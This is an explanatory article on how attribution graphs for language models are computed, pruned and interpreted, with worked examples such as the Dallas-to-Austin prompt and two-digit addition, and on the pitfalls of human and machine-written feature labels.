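# Feature labeling, supernodes and the human reading of attribution graphs

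## From a prompt to a pruned attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one word in response to one prompt. Its nodes represent pieces of the model's internal activity, and its edges show how strongly one piece affects another. Attribution graphs are used in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what neural networks do by describing their internal parts and how those parts interact. The method builds on earlier work by Dunefsky and colleagues and took its present form in two papers from the AI company Anthropic in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the technique, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

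The best-known example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a capable model completes with "Austin". A person would probably first recall that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. A model might take the same two steps, or it might have memorized the ending from a similar sentence in its training data. The output is the same either way, so finding out which happened requires examining the model's internal computation.

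Software computes the graph, and people then interpret it. Readers of a finished diagram can easily mistake interpretation for computation, because a box labeled "Texas" looks as much like a measurement as the arrow coming out of it. This section describes what the software computes.

### Features and transcoders

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces one new token at a time. At each token position, it keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer updates. A layer consists mainly of attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which uses many neurons to process information within each position.

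Neurons make poor nodes for a diagram because most are polysemantic, meaning that each one responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept across many neurons. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network that re-expresses the same activity in different units, called features. A feature is active on few inputs and often matches a recognizable concept, such as Texas or the end of a plural noun subject.

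The auxiliary network in these graphs is usually a transcoder, which learns to reproduce the output of an MLP layer from its input. An encoder turns the input vector into one number per feature, called the feature's activation, and sets activations below a threshold to zero. A decoder then multiplies each active feature's fixed output vector by that feature's activation and adds up the results. Training penalizes both reconstruction error and having many features active at once. The transcoder has far more features than the input vector has dimensions, and Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, put the usual ratio at 32 to 1 or higher.

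A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has features that read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. These extra connections are meant to shorten the graph. On the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT collapsed this chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model amplifies the concept step by step, the CLT graph omits those steps.

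To test how well a transcoder substitutes for a model's MLPs, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of a small 18-layer research model with their largest CLT and compared its most likely next token with the original model's. The two agreed on about half of the test prompts, which were chosen to exclude easy cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest CLT had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalized reconstruction error was roughly 22%.

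These gaps are too large to ignore, so the method corrects for them separately on each prompt. At every layer and token position, the software calculates the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version and adds it back as a constant. It also freezes the attention patterns, and the scaling factors that normalize the residual stream, at their values from the original run. The patched system, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the outputs match by construction, the match is not evidence that the two systems reach the answer by the same mechanism, so researchers also test their readings on the original model.

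### What the nodes and edges mean

The graph has four types of node. Input-token nodes represent the tokens of the prompt. Feature nodes represent a feature active at a particular position, so a feature active on two tokens gives two nodes. Error nodes represent the corrections just described. They have no inputs and no interpretation, and Ameisen and colleagues say they "pop out of nowhere". Output nodes represent candidate next tokens. The open-source library by Hanna and colleagues includes the most likely candidates until they make up 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

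An edge runs from a token, feature or error node to a feature or output node, and it records a direct effect. For an edge that starts at a feature *s* and ends at a node *t*, its weight is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source feature on this prompt and w(s→t) is a linear weight connecting source to target. If a Texas feature has an activation of 12 and the weight from it to the output "Austin" is 0.5, the edge is 6. Edges can be negative, in which case the source holds the target back. The edges into a feature add up to the input that the feature receives before its threshold applies. So within the local replacement model the edges are exact bookkeeping, and any doubt about them concerns how well that model stands in for the real one.

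The arithmetic is this simple only because the attention patterns are frozen, which also means that a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why attention moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give an example where the graph therefore misses the interesting part of the computation. Asked to continue a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku produces "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier token "Sally" but doesn't show how the model picked out that token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later extended the graphs by breaking each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions. For the Aunt Sally passage, they found attention heads that attend to names in general and to names of aunts and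 uncles in particular.

### Influence along paths

An edge measures only the direct effect of one node on another, so the software also computes each node's influence on the output, which includes effects that pass through intermediate nodes. It first takes the absolute value of every edge weight, then rescales the weights of the edges into each node to sum to 1, so that each weight is a share of the target node's input. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from that node to the output.

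An invented graph with one input token, one feature and two error nodes is enough to show the calculation.

| Edge | Weight | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|
| Texas feature → "Austin" | 6 | 0.60 |
| "Dallas" token → "Austin" | 2 | 0.20 |
| Error node 1 → "Austin" | 2 | 0.20 |
| "Dallas" token → Texas feature | 3 | 0.75 |
| Error node 2 → Texas feature | 1 | 0.25 |

The "Dallas" token reaches "Austin" along two paths. The direct path has strength 0.20, and the path through the Texas feature has strength 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. The token's total influence is 0.65, most of it through the Texas feature. The Texas feature has an influence of 0.60.

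These figures would all be the same if the edge from the Texas feature to "Austin" were −6. A high influence means that a node matters, but an analyst has to check the signed edges to learn whether it pushes toward the answer or away from it.

There is some evidence that influence tracks real effects. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off the features in the graph and recorded how the activations of later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between influence and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical ordering. A feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of switching it off better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. These are averages, and with a correlation of 0.72, many individual edges could still mislead.

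### Pruning, completeness and replacement

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total. This share, called the pruning threshold, is usually 0.8. A second pass does the same for edges, with a threshold of about 0.98. These settings typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary and that they chose them by hand to keep graphs manageable. A stricter or looser threshold can change the node count severalfold.

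Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph covers. The completeness score is the average share of each node's inputs that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to more influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of end-to-end influence that flows from input tokens to the output through features alone. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applies both scores to whole conversations and classes them as sufficiency metrics.

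In the invented graph, the output "Austin" gets 0.80 of its input from nodes other than errors, and the Texas feature gets 0.75. With a weight of 1 for the output and 0.60 for the feature, completeness is (0.80 + 0.45) / 1.60, or about 0.78. Replacement is 0.65, because 0.20 of the influence on the output comes directly from one error node and 0.15 comes from the other through the Texas feature. Completeness is higher because it counts the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, whereas replacement excludes every path that begins in an error.

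The difference grows with longer chains because errors can enter at more points. On one test prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report similar completeness scores for a CLT (0.80) and per-layer transcoders (0.78), but replacement scores of 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the per-layer transcoders.

Both scores also apply to a subgraph, the smaller set of nodes that an analyst selects to present as the circuit. Everything left out then counts as error. Dropping the Texas feature from the invented graph would leave only the direct path, and both scores would fall to 0.20. Neither score depends on the node labels, so getting every label wrong would not change either score.

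### The usual reading of the Dallas prompt

Lindsey and colleagues ran the prompt on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the word "Fact:" in front. In their reading, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate say-X features. Say-X features promote a particular next token or family of tokens, in this case the names of capitals. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". The common shorthand, Dallas → Texas → Austin, leaves out the route from "capital", without which nothing would lead the model to name a capital.

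They concluded that the model carries out the two steps and that a shortcut operates alongside them. Their interventions on the original model support the first conclusion. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the features for saying a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The finding also holds in Gemma-2-2B, a small, much weaker open-weight model from Google. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues traced a reworded version of the prompt in this model. They again found Texas features followed by features for saying "Austin", together with paths that go straight from Dallas to Austin. They caution that such graphs are "execution traces". The Dallas graph shows how a model got to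 Austin on one occasion, but does not directly show how the model stores facts about capitals.

### What remains for the analyst

None of the names in that account came from the graph. The software identifies a feature node by its layer, token position and index number, such as layer 8, position 3, feature 3829. A pruned graph often contains hundreds of these nodes and tens of thousands of edges. For the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B, Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, counted 1,182 features left after they filtered by influence. They compared this with a human-annotated circuit for the same prompt on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and graphs. That circuit has 21 features in five named groups. Its completeness score is 0.70 and its replacement score is 0.30, which means that it accounts for less than a third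 of the end-to-end influence.

An analyst has to label the features, which means working out what each one responds to or promotes and describing it in a few words. The analyst also has to decide which nodes seem to play the same role and should be grouped into supernodes, and which nodes and paths belong in the circuit. To test the circuit, the analyst then changes the selected features in the original model and checks whether the output and the later features respond as the circuit predicts.

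Public tools support all of this. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the circuit-tracer library and a browser version on Neuronpedia, where users can annotate graphs without writing code. The library's PyPI page, *circuit-tracer*, lists ready-made transcoders for open models of up to 27 billion parameters. The decisions still take a few hours per circuit by Anthropic's estimate, even for prompts of only tens of words, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

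## Inspecting and labeling features in the graph interface

Analysts read an attribution graph node by node. The public interface for this work began as a tool Ameisen and colleagues built for their own research, and Hanna and colleagues then connected it to the circuit-tracer library. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graph data of little use without such an interface, but warn that the interface takes some time to learn.

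### A session in the interface

Lin (2025) announced the browser version on Neuronpedia's blog in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*. The analyst picks a model, types a prompt and clicks a button, and a graph appears a few seconds later. One pane shows the whole pruned graph and has a control for pruning it further. Clicking a node there brings up a list of the nodes that most affect it and those it most affects. Another pane shows the evidence about the feature and has a box for its label. The last pane holds the subgraph the analyst is building.

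On the Dallas prompt, an analyst might naturally start by clicking the output node for "Austin". Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) note in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that people who trace circuits often search backward from the output. The list of neighbors shows which features contribute most to "Austin", and the analyst clicks one to see what kind of feature it is.

The top activations are passages of text with the tokens where the feature is active highlighted. The software collects them by running the model over a large dataset, recording the feature's activation on every token, and sorting the activations into bands from strong to weak. It then shows sample passages from each band. The strongest band is usually the most informative, but the weaker ones can reveal a second meaning. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found a feature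 that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". An analyst who read only the strongest passages would label it "synergy" and not know why it appears in a graph about basketball.

Below the passages are the feature's logit effects, the output tokens that it directly makes more or less likely. Apart from a scaling factor, the effect on a token *v* is a dot product:

effect on *v* = *d* · *u(v)*

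Here *d* is the feature's output vector and *u(v)* is the vector the model uses in its last step to score token *v*. The calculation leaves out everything that later layers do with the feature's output, so it is more informative for features near the end of the model than for early ones.

A feature's top activations and logit effects are the same in every graph where it appears, but its edges to neighboring nodes are specific to one prompt. The analyst can use all three to label the feature, for example "say Austin", and then pins its node to add it to the subgraph. The analyst next clicks the node's strongest input, perhaps a feature whose top activations are all about Texas, and continues this way back to the input tokens. The subgraph pane draws the weighted edges between the pinned nodes, and the analyst can merge nodes with similar roles into supernodes.

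For layers 16 to 25 of Gemma-2-2B, hovering over a feature shows a default label written by a language model, so the analyst sees a suggested label before any of the evidence. Ameisen and colleagues also sometimes started from machine-written labels, but generally found human ones more reliable.

The displayed graph can also reflect choices made before the reader sees it. For their published graphs, Lindsey and colleagues tagged some key nodes so that pruning would keep them, and merged all the error nodes at each token position into one. A node's height shows its layer in the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, but Lindsey and colleagues used it to show the length of the longest path from the input tokens to that node. Every edge in their graphs therefore points upward, but a reader can no longer tell from height alone whether a feature is in an early or late layer.

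### Saving, sharing and steering

The page's URL stores the whole circuit, including the pinned nodes, groups and labels, so users can share the circuit by sending the link. A script can also extract the nodes from the URL and intervene on them. Neuronpedia has buttons for saving and loading subgraphs, and it accepts graphs from other software. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* describes the file format, which has a field for the creation time and optional fields for the settings that generated the graph. The optional fields are worth filling in because anyone reproducing the graph needs to know how many output tokens it covers and how much of it was pruned.

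Ameisen and colleagues released a simplified version of the interface they use internally for rapid exploration. The internal version arranges its analysis tools as "widgets" on a grid that the user can rearrange, which made it easier to try new ways of viewing features and to show dozens or thousands of them at once. They left some of these tools out of the public release and suggest that practitioners reimplement them. They describe the public version as useful for inspecting graphs that already have labels, which is easier than labeling a new one.

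Since August 2025, users have also been able to steer the model from the graph page. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) demonstrates this on the Dallas graph. The user selects a node or supernode, sets a strength and runs the model again. The model answered "Albany", the capital of New York, when the Texas supernode was turned down, and "Texas" when the "capital" supernode was turned down. Users can also add a feature that is not in the graph by searching for it, choosing the token position where it should act and setting its strength. Adding a California feature changed the answer to "Sacramento", as the same swap had done in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Such results support a label but do not establish its exact wording, since features that stood for something a little broader than Texas could produce the same change.

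In the circuit-tracer library, the analyst specifies an intervention by giving the feature's layer, position, index number and desired activation. The library returns the new output scores and activations of the other features, so the analyst can check the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

When Lin wrote about steering, the browser version did not yet work for Qwen3-4B, the second model on the site, and prompts for that model could have at most 64 tokens. Neuronpedia has since added graphs that also trace attention.

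### How long a graph takes

Lindsey and colleagues gave the most often cited estimate of how long it takes to interpret a graph. When the method works, they write, key mechanisms can "pop out in under ten minutes" to a trained eye, and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. Validation can take longer.

Later papers cite the figure in a slightly different sense. Patel and colleagues say that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours, but an analyst can see the overall picture long before labeling every node that matters. Birardi and Paulo estimate that an experienced circuit tracer needs about two hours per prompt to read a graph manually. Both papers cite work by Lindsey and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The estimate is a rule of thumb from people who built the tools, for prompts where the tools worked. Newcomers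 will probably need longer. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire AI recorded a two-part video series for them, *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, on generating and analyzing graphs.

At a pruning threshold of 0.7, the Gemma-2-2B graphs that Patel and colleagues annotated had about 585 features each. An analyst who spends one to two hours on such a graph has at most about 12 seconds per feature, which is too short to read even a few passages. Analysts therefore open only some of the nodes, and which ones they open depends on the order of the search. An analyst who searches backward along the strongest edges soon reaches the features with large direct effects, but may never open a feature whose influence runs through many weak edges, even if its total influence is high.

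### Input features and say-X features

Ameisen and colleagues found input features to be one of the two kinds easiest to label. These features are common in early layers and activate on a specific token or a group of closely related tokens. Their top activations are usually enough to label them, because the same word is highlighted in passage after passage.

An analyst labeling a feature has to decide which of its properties to name. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different cases and contexts. The only property that matters for the acronym is that the word begins with a D. The analyst learns this from the prompt and the features downstream, since the top activations alone suggest the label "digital". Lindsey and colleagues give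 a similar example from the Dallas graph, where one of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in Texas. The legal part of its meaning plays little role in finding the capital, though it could be important on another prompt.

Say-X features, which promote a particular token or a family of similar ones, are common in late layers. Their logit effects often list the promoted tokens, but the best evidence is usually the token that follows the highlighted one in the top activations. These features are easy to mislabel because the highlighting falls on the token before the one they promote. Lin describes a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that a language model, working from the highlighted tokens, had labeled "citation numbers". The next token was "8" in every sampled passage, so a better label is "say 8". The top logit effects were unrelated to the number, so an analyst who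 relied on them would also have missed it.

Birardi and Paulo found a similar case in a Gemma-2-2B graph for the Dallas prompt. Feature 74108 is active on the final "is", so it could pass for a detector of that word. They tested it on five other prompts and found it active on "as", "the" and "is". Its activation was strongest by far, at about 63, on the "the" just before "capital city", compared with 3.6 on the original prompt. They labeled it "Say (capital)", which is clearly better than "is" but may still be too narrow, because the feature also reached 26.3 on the "is" in "The capital city of Texas is", where the next word is "Austin". It could promote the word "capital", the names of capitals, or both, and these are different steps in a circuit.

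An analyst also needs to check the sign of a feature's logit effect. In late layers, Lindsey and colleagues often saw features that are active just before a particular token but make that token *less* likely. One of them is active where "Austin" is the likely next word and lowers its probability. An analyst who looked only at the top activations would probably label it "say Austin", the opposite of its effect. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence but are unsure of their exact role.

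A label can also be broader than the feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Each feature that an analyst might label "say during" was active on only some of the prompts. The label describes what such a feature promotes but omits the conditions under which it is active, which presumably distinguish it from the other "say during" features.

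### Middle-layer features and their neighbors

Features in the middle layers are often more abstract and harder to label. Their top activations may have no single word in common, and their logit effects may show no clear pattern because much of their effect runs through later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also look at the features that a middle-layer feature connects to in the graph. They found that even imperfect labels let them see significant structure, but say their interpretations are typically much too coarse to match a feature's precise pattern of activation.

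Using a feature's neighbors to label it can make the reasoning circular. In an invented example, a middle-layer feature has top activations about oil companies, cattle ranches and a few southern cities. The labels "Texas", "the American South" and "the oil business" would all fit. In the Dallas graph, the feature receives a strong edge from "Dallas" and sends a strong edge to "say Austin", so the analyst chooses "Texas". The finished diagram shows Dallas → Texas → say Austin, and a reader takes the middle box as evidence that the model worked out the state. But the analyst chose that label because they expected a step through Texas there. If they had chosen "the American South", the edge weights would be the same, but the diagram would no longer show the model identifying the state.

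An analyst can use a feature's neighbors as evidence without circular reasoning. A strong edge from the "Dallas" token, for example, is good evidence that the word "Dallas" helped to activate the feature, regardless of the feature's label. The reasoning becomes circular when the analyst picks a meaning because it completes a story and then cites that meaning as support for the story.

One precaution is to write a provisional label from the top activations and logit effects before looking at the edges. Another is to try the feature on new prompts. If "Texas" is right, the feature should also be active when the prompt mentions Houston and inactive when it mentions Oakland. Lindsey and colleagues tested a whole circuit in a similar way. They replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt, made a new graph and found California features where the Texas features had been. They also settled their labels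 and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention. This kept them from adjusting the labels to fit the results, but they had already seen the graph, which could still have biased the labels.

Ignoring a feature's neighbors can also lead to poor labels. Patel and colleagues had a language model write labels using only text examples and logit effects, without information about edges. On arithmetic prompts, the labels for the resulting groups were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found. Arithmetic is the only domain where researchers have been able to check labels against a complete record of what each feature does.

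### Checking labels against 10,000 sums

Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Two-digit addition has few enough problems to test them all, so they ran the model on 10,000 prompts, one for every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each feature, they recorded the activation on the "=" token and plotted it on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. They call this an operand plot. It covers every problem in the domain, so readers don't have to guess at any part of the pattern.

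A feature for one particular sum makes a diagonal line on the grid, and a feature for approximate sums makes a diagonal band. A feature that depends on the last digits of both numbers makes a lattice of points.

Ameisen and colleagues used these plots to trace several parallel paths for 36+59. In the path for the last digits, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, with features for totals around 92. Together, all these paths lead to features for sums ending in 95.

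Before they had the plots, the researchers labeled these features from text examples, as they would for any other prompt, and made what they describe as "numerous mistakes". For example, they mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because of the numbers that followed it in the text. The two labels differ only on problems where the "_6 + _9" feature is inactive.

| Problem | Would a "_6 + _9" feature be active? | Would a "sum ends in 5" feature be active? |
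|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 = 95 | Yes | Yes |
| 16 + 29 = 45 | Yes | Yes |
| 37 + 58 = 95 | No | Yes |
| 12 + 23 = 35 | No | Yes |
| 36 + 58 = 94 | No | No |

An operand plot makes it easy to tell a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 from a feature for any sum ending in 5. The first is active on 100 of the 10,000 problems, which form a lattice of separate points, while the second is active on 1,000, which form diagonal stripes. A list of top activations makes the distinction harder to see because it contains only passages where the feature is active. For the first feature, it would leave out 37 + 58, whose sum also ends in 5. A very attentive analyst might notice that the same two digits keep recurring, but Lindsey and colleagues found addition features at work in quite different kinds of text that call for a sum, where the two numbers may be much harder to spot.

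The wiring offered another clue, because a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions. If the feature draws only on the last digit *a* of the first number and the last digit *b* of the second, the input has the form

*h(a, b) = f(a) + g(b) + c*

where *c* is a constant. It follows that

*h(6, 9) + h(7, 8) = h(6, 8) + h(7, 9)*

because both sides contain *f(6)*, *f(7)*, *g(8)* and *g(9)* once each. Suppose the feature is active on both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Both terms on the left are then above the threshold, so at least one term on the right must be above it too. But 6 + 8 ends in 4 and 7 + 9 ends in 6. No feature that takes its input directly from the two digits can therefore be active on all the sums ending in 5 and no others. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It explains why features like "_6 + _9", which they call lookup table features, have to come in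 between. For the analyst, it means that a feature fed directly by the digit features is unlikely to be a general "sum ends in 5" feature. Here the neighbors do improve a label, and the argument isn't circular, because the labels of the digit features rest on evidence of their own.

Ameisen and colleagues also found it hard to distinguish features for approximate numbers that differed only in precision. They had trouble, too, deciding whether a feature responded to a narrow set of inputs or only seemed to because those inputs were common in the dataset. This second problem can also arise outside arithmetic. If most of the passages about state government in a dataset came from Texas, a reader could easily label a feature for state government "Texas".

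Ameisen and colleagues do not report how many labels they had to correct, so the addition case gives no error rate. It does show that experienced researchers chose wrong labels that the text examples seemed to support, even for features with unusually clear meanings. They expect the problem to be worse for features involved in refusing harmful requests, which come in dozens of gradations and have no operand plot to tell them apart. They suspect that labels such as "harmful request" and "unknown entity" lump together features with different roles at different depths of the model. The addition case makes this conjecture reasonable.

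Even a perfect label describes only the transcoder feature, which may not match the model's own representation. Other researchers have presented evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. In their joint review of circuit research, Lindsey and colleagues note that attribution graphs for addition do not seem to recover this structure and show lookup table features instead.

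### What short passages leave out

When analysts read top activations, they tend to look for the cause of a feature's activity in the highlighted token and the few words before it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, call this locality bias and measured how far it could mislead. They worked with individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and chose 128 MLP neurons at random from each layer. For each neuron they collected the 20 passages that activated it most strongly, from 1,000 web documents cut to 128 tokens each. They then estimated how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation *m*:

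contribution of token *i* = *xᵢ* · ∂*m*/∂*xᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is the vector that represents token *i* at the model's input, and the derivative measures how sensitive the activation is to that vector. If nearby words were enough to explain the activation, the last few tokens would account for nearly all of the total.

The eight preceding tokens explained the neurons' activity well only in the first three layers. In later layers, a growing share of the activity depended on tokens further back. A highlighted word therefore shows where a neuron is active, but from the fourth layer on, a good part of the reason may lie outside a short snippet. A feature that seems to respond to the word "it" could depend on a topic introduced fifty tokens earlier.

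Arora and colleagues found a similar problem on the output side, mainly in early layers. For 100 documents, they looked for the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the correct next token. In the first layer, that neuron was at an earlier position than the prediction more than half of the time, so its effect had to travel through later parts of the model to reach the output. Logit effects measure only the direct route from a feature to the next token and therefore miss this kind of influence.

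The measurements concern neurons, and transcoder features may behave somewhat differently. The documents measured were also limited to 128 tokens, so the results can't show how much would come from further back in a longer text. Still, the cause seems general, because attention carries information between distant tokens in every layer, and a transcoder feature in a later layer reads from the same residual stream as the neurons it replaces.

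A short passage is usually enough to label an input feature. For a middle-layer feature, the analyst should read more of the text around the highlighted token and check which earlier positions its input edges come from, since the graph covers the whole prompt. Short passages explain middle-layer features worst, so analysts have the most reason to rely on neighboring features when labeling them, which makes the risk of circular labels harder to avoid.

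## Feature labels written by language models

A language model can read the top activations of every feature in a graph, including features an analyst has no time to open, and label each one. Researchers call this automated interpretability, and it produces the default labels on Neuronpedia. The same procedure can also score each label, and how far to trust the labels depends largely on what that score measures.

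### Explaining and scoring

The standard procedure comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), who applied it to neurons. An explainer model reads passages annotated with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description. A simulator model then receives the description and passages without the annotations, and predicts the activation on every token. The simulation score is the correlation between the true activations *a* and the predictions *p*:

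*r* = cov(*a*, *p*) / (σₐ × σₚ)

Here cov is the covariance and each σ is a standard deviation. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the actual values score about 0. Predictions that are all double the actual values still score 1, because the score depends only on how closely the two rise and fall together.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model and to simulate their activations from those descriptions. Most descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4 did worse than human writers. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8.

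Later work moved from neurons to features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) described the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAEs are closely related to transcoders, but they reconstruct a vector of model activity from that same vector. For each feature, the explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, read 40 passages of 32 tokens and wrote a description. These descriptions scored much higher than descriptions of neurons.

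Paulo and colleagues also introduced cheaper ways to score descriptions. In detection, a scorer model reads the description and a mix of passages, then picks out the passages that activate the feature. It doesn't have to find the right token or predict how strong the activation is. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the description. With a Llama 70B scorer, scoring 100,000 features cost about $590 by detection and at least $3,600 by simulation. All three scores agreed moderately with human ratings of 81 descriptions, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

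A description can fail by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it also covers "bus stop", while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses "won't stop". Simulation scoring tends to favor the broad description. Detection can too if the inactive passages are random web text, because hardly any of them will contain "stop" and the broad description will almost always pick out the right passages. Detection can reveal the mistake only if the inactive passages include phrases like "bus stop".

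Paulo and colleagues found that when an explainer saw only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, it wrote specific descriptions that often failed on weaker activations. Passages from the whole range of activations gave better coverage, but sometimes the descriptions became too vague to be useful. They also expected 32-token passages to work badly for features that depend on longer contexts, and left those features for future work.

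### Describing what a feature does

All of these scores test whether a description predicts when a feature is active. An attribution graph also needs labels for what a feature does to later features and to the output. OpenAI acknowledged this gap from the start. A neuron that is active on periods might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and the description "periods" would score equally well in both cases.

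Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. The feature's detection score was only 0.6. They suggest describing such features by their effects. This is often easier because a late feature's effect may be a single obvious family of words, while describing when it is active may require the explainer to reconstruct much of the computation that leads up to it.

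*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons by intervening on those neurons. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, cite it as evidence that the neurons lacked causal influence on the concepts in their descriptions. The 2025 paper compares the usual descriptions, based on top activations, with two kinds based on outputs. For the first kind, the explainer model reads the feature's logit effects. For the second, the researchers set the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and give the explainer model the tokens whose scores change most. The second method takes more compute but also includes effects that pass through later layers.

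Every description went through two tests. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers steered the feature and two random features, generating one set of texts for each. A judge model then had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

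Descriptions based on top activations usually did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally worked best on both. Even then, success on the output test reached only 45% to 50% for features in MLP layers, compared with about 66% for features in the residual stream. The MLP figure is probably more relevant to attribution graphs because their features stand in for MLPs, although the test did not include transcoders.

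The two kinds of description can complement each other. One feature in the study is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, these descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 the output description was a more general version of the input description. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. An analyst who reads only one kind of description would therefore often miss something, even if it is accurate.

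Neuronpedia's method for labeling graph features, np_max-act-logits, also combines the two kinds of evidence. The explainer receives the top-activating tokens, the tokens immediately after them, and the tokens the feature promotes most. If the tokens that come after share a pattern, the explainer writes "say" and names the pattern. This is how the layer 20 feature once labeled "citation numbers" became "say 8". The prompt also includes an instruction to omit padding such as "tokens related to the word", because labels must fit into a crowded interface.

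Lin gives a second before-and-after example from layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B. The older method described one feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code. The new method labeled it "cities" because the promoted tokens were all cities. This label is much easier to read, but the analyst can no longer tell from it whether the feature responds to cities or promotes them. "Say a city" would be clearer, and the difference matters in a graph about state capitals. Lin also warns that the method may miss subtle patterns in longer texts because it often uses lists of tokens without their full context, though Lin had not yet found an example.

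Short labels can also fail to distinguish one feature from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that experts had labeled by hand and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features in 18 layers. Some of them were active mainly in scientific text, and others predicted verb forms such as "are". The data come from two models, and the experts had labeled many features from the same area of grammar, so the overlap may be unusually high. But machine-written labels are about as short, and a detection score can't reveal the problem, because "plural nouns" could predict all 101 features well without distinguishing any of them. McCann therefore proposes testing a label on passages where its feature is active and a similar feature is not, and on passages where only the similar feature is active.

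### A model and an expert on the Texas circuit

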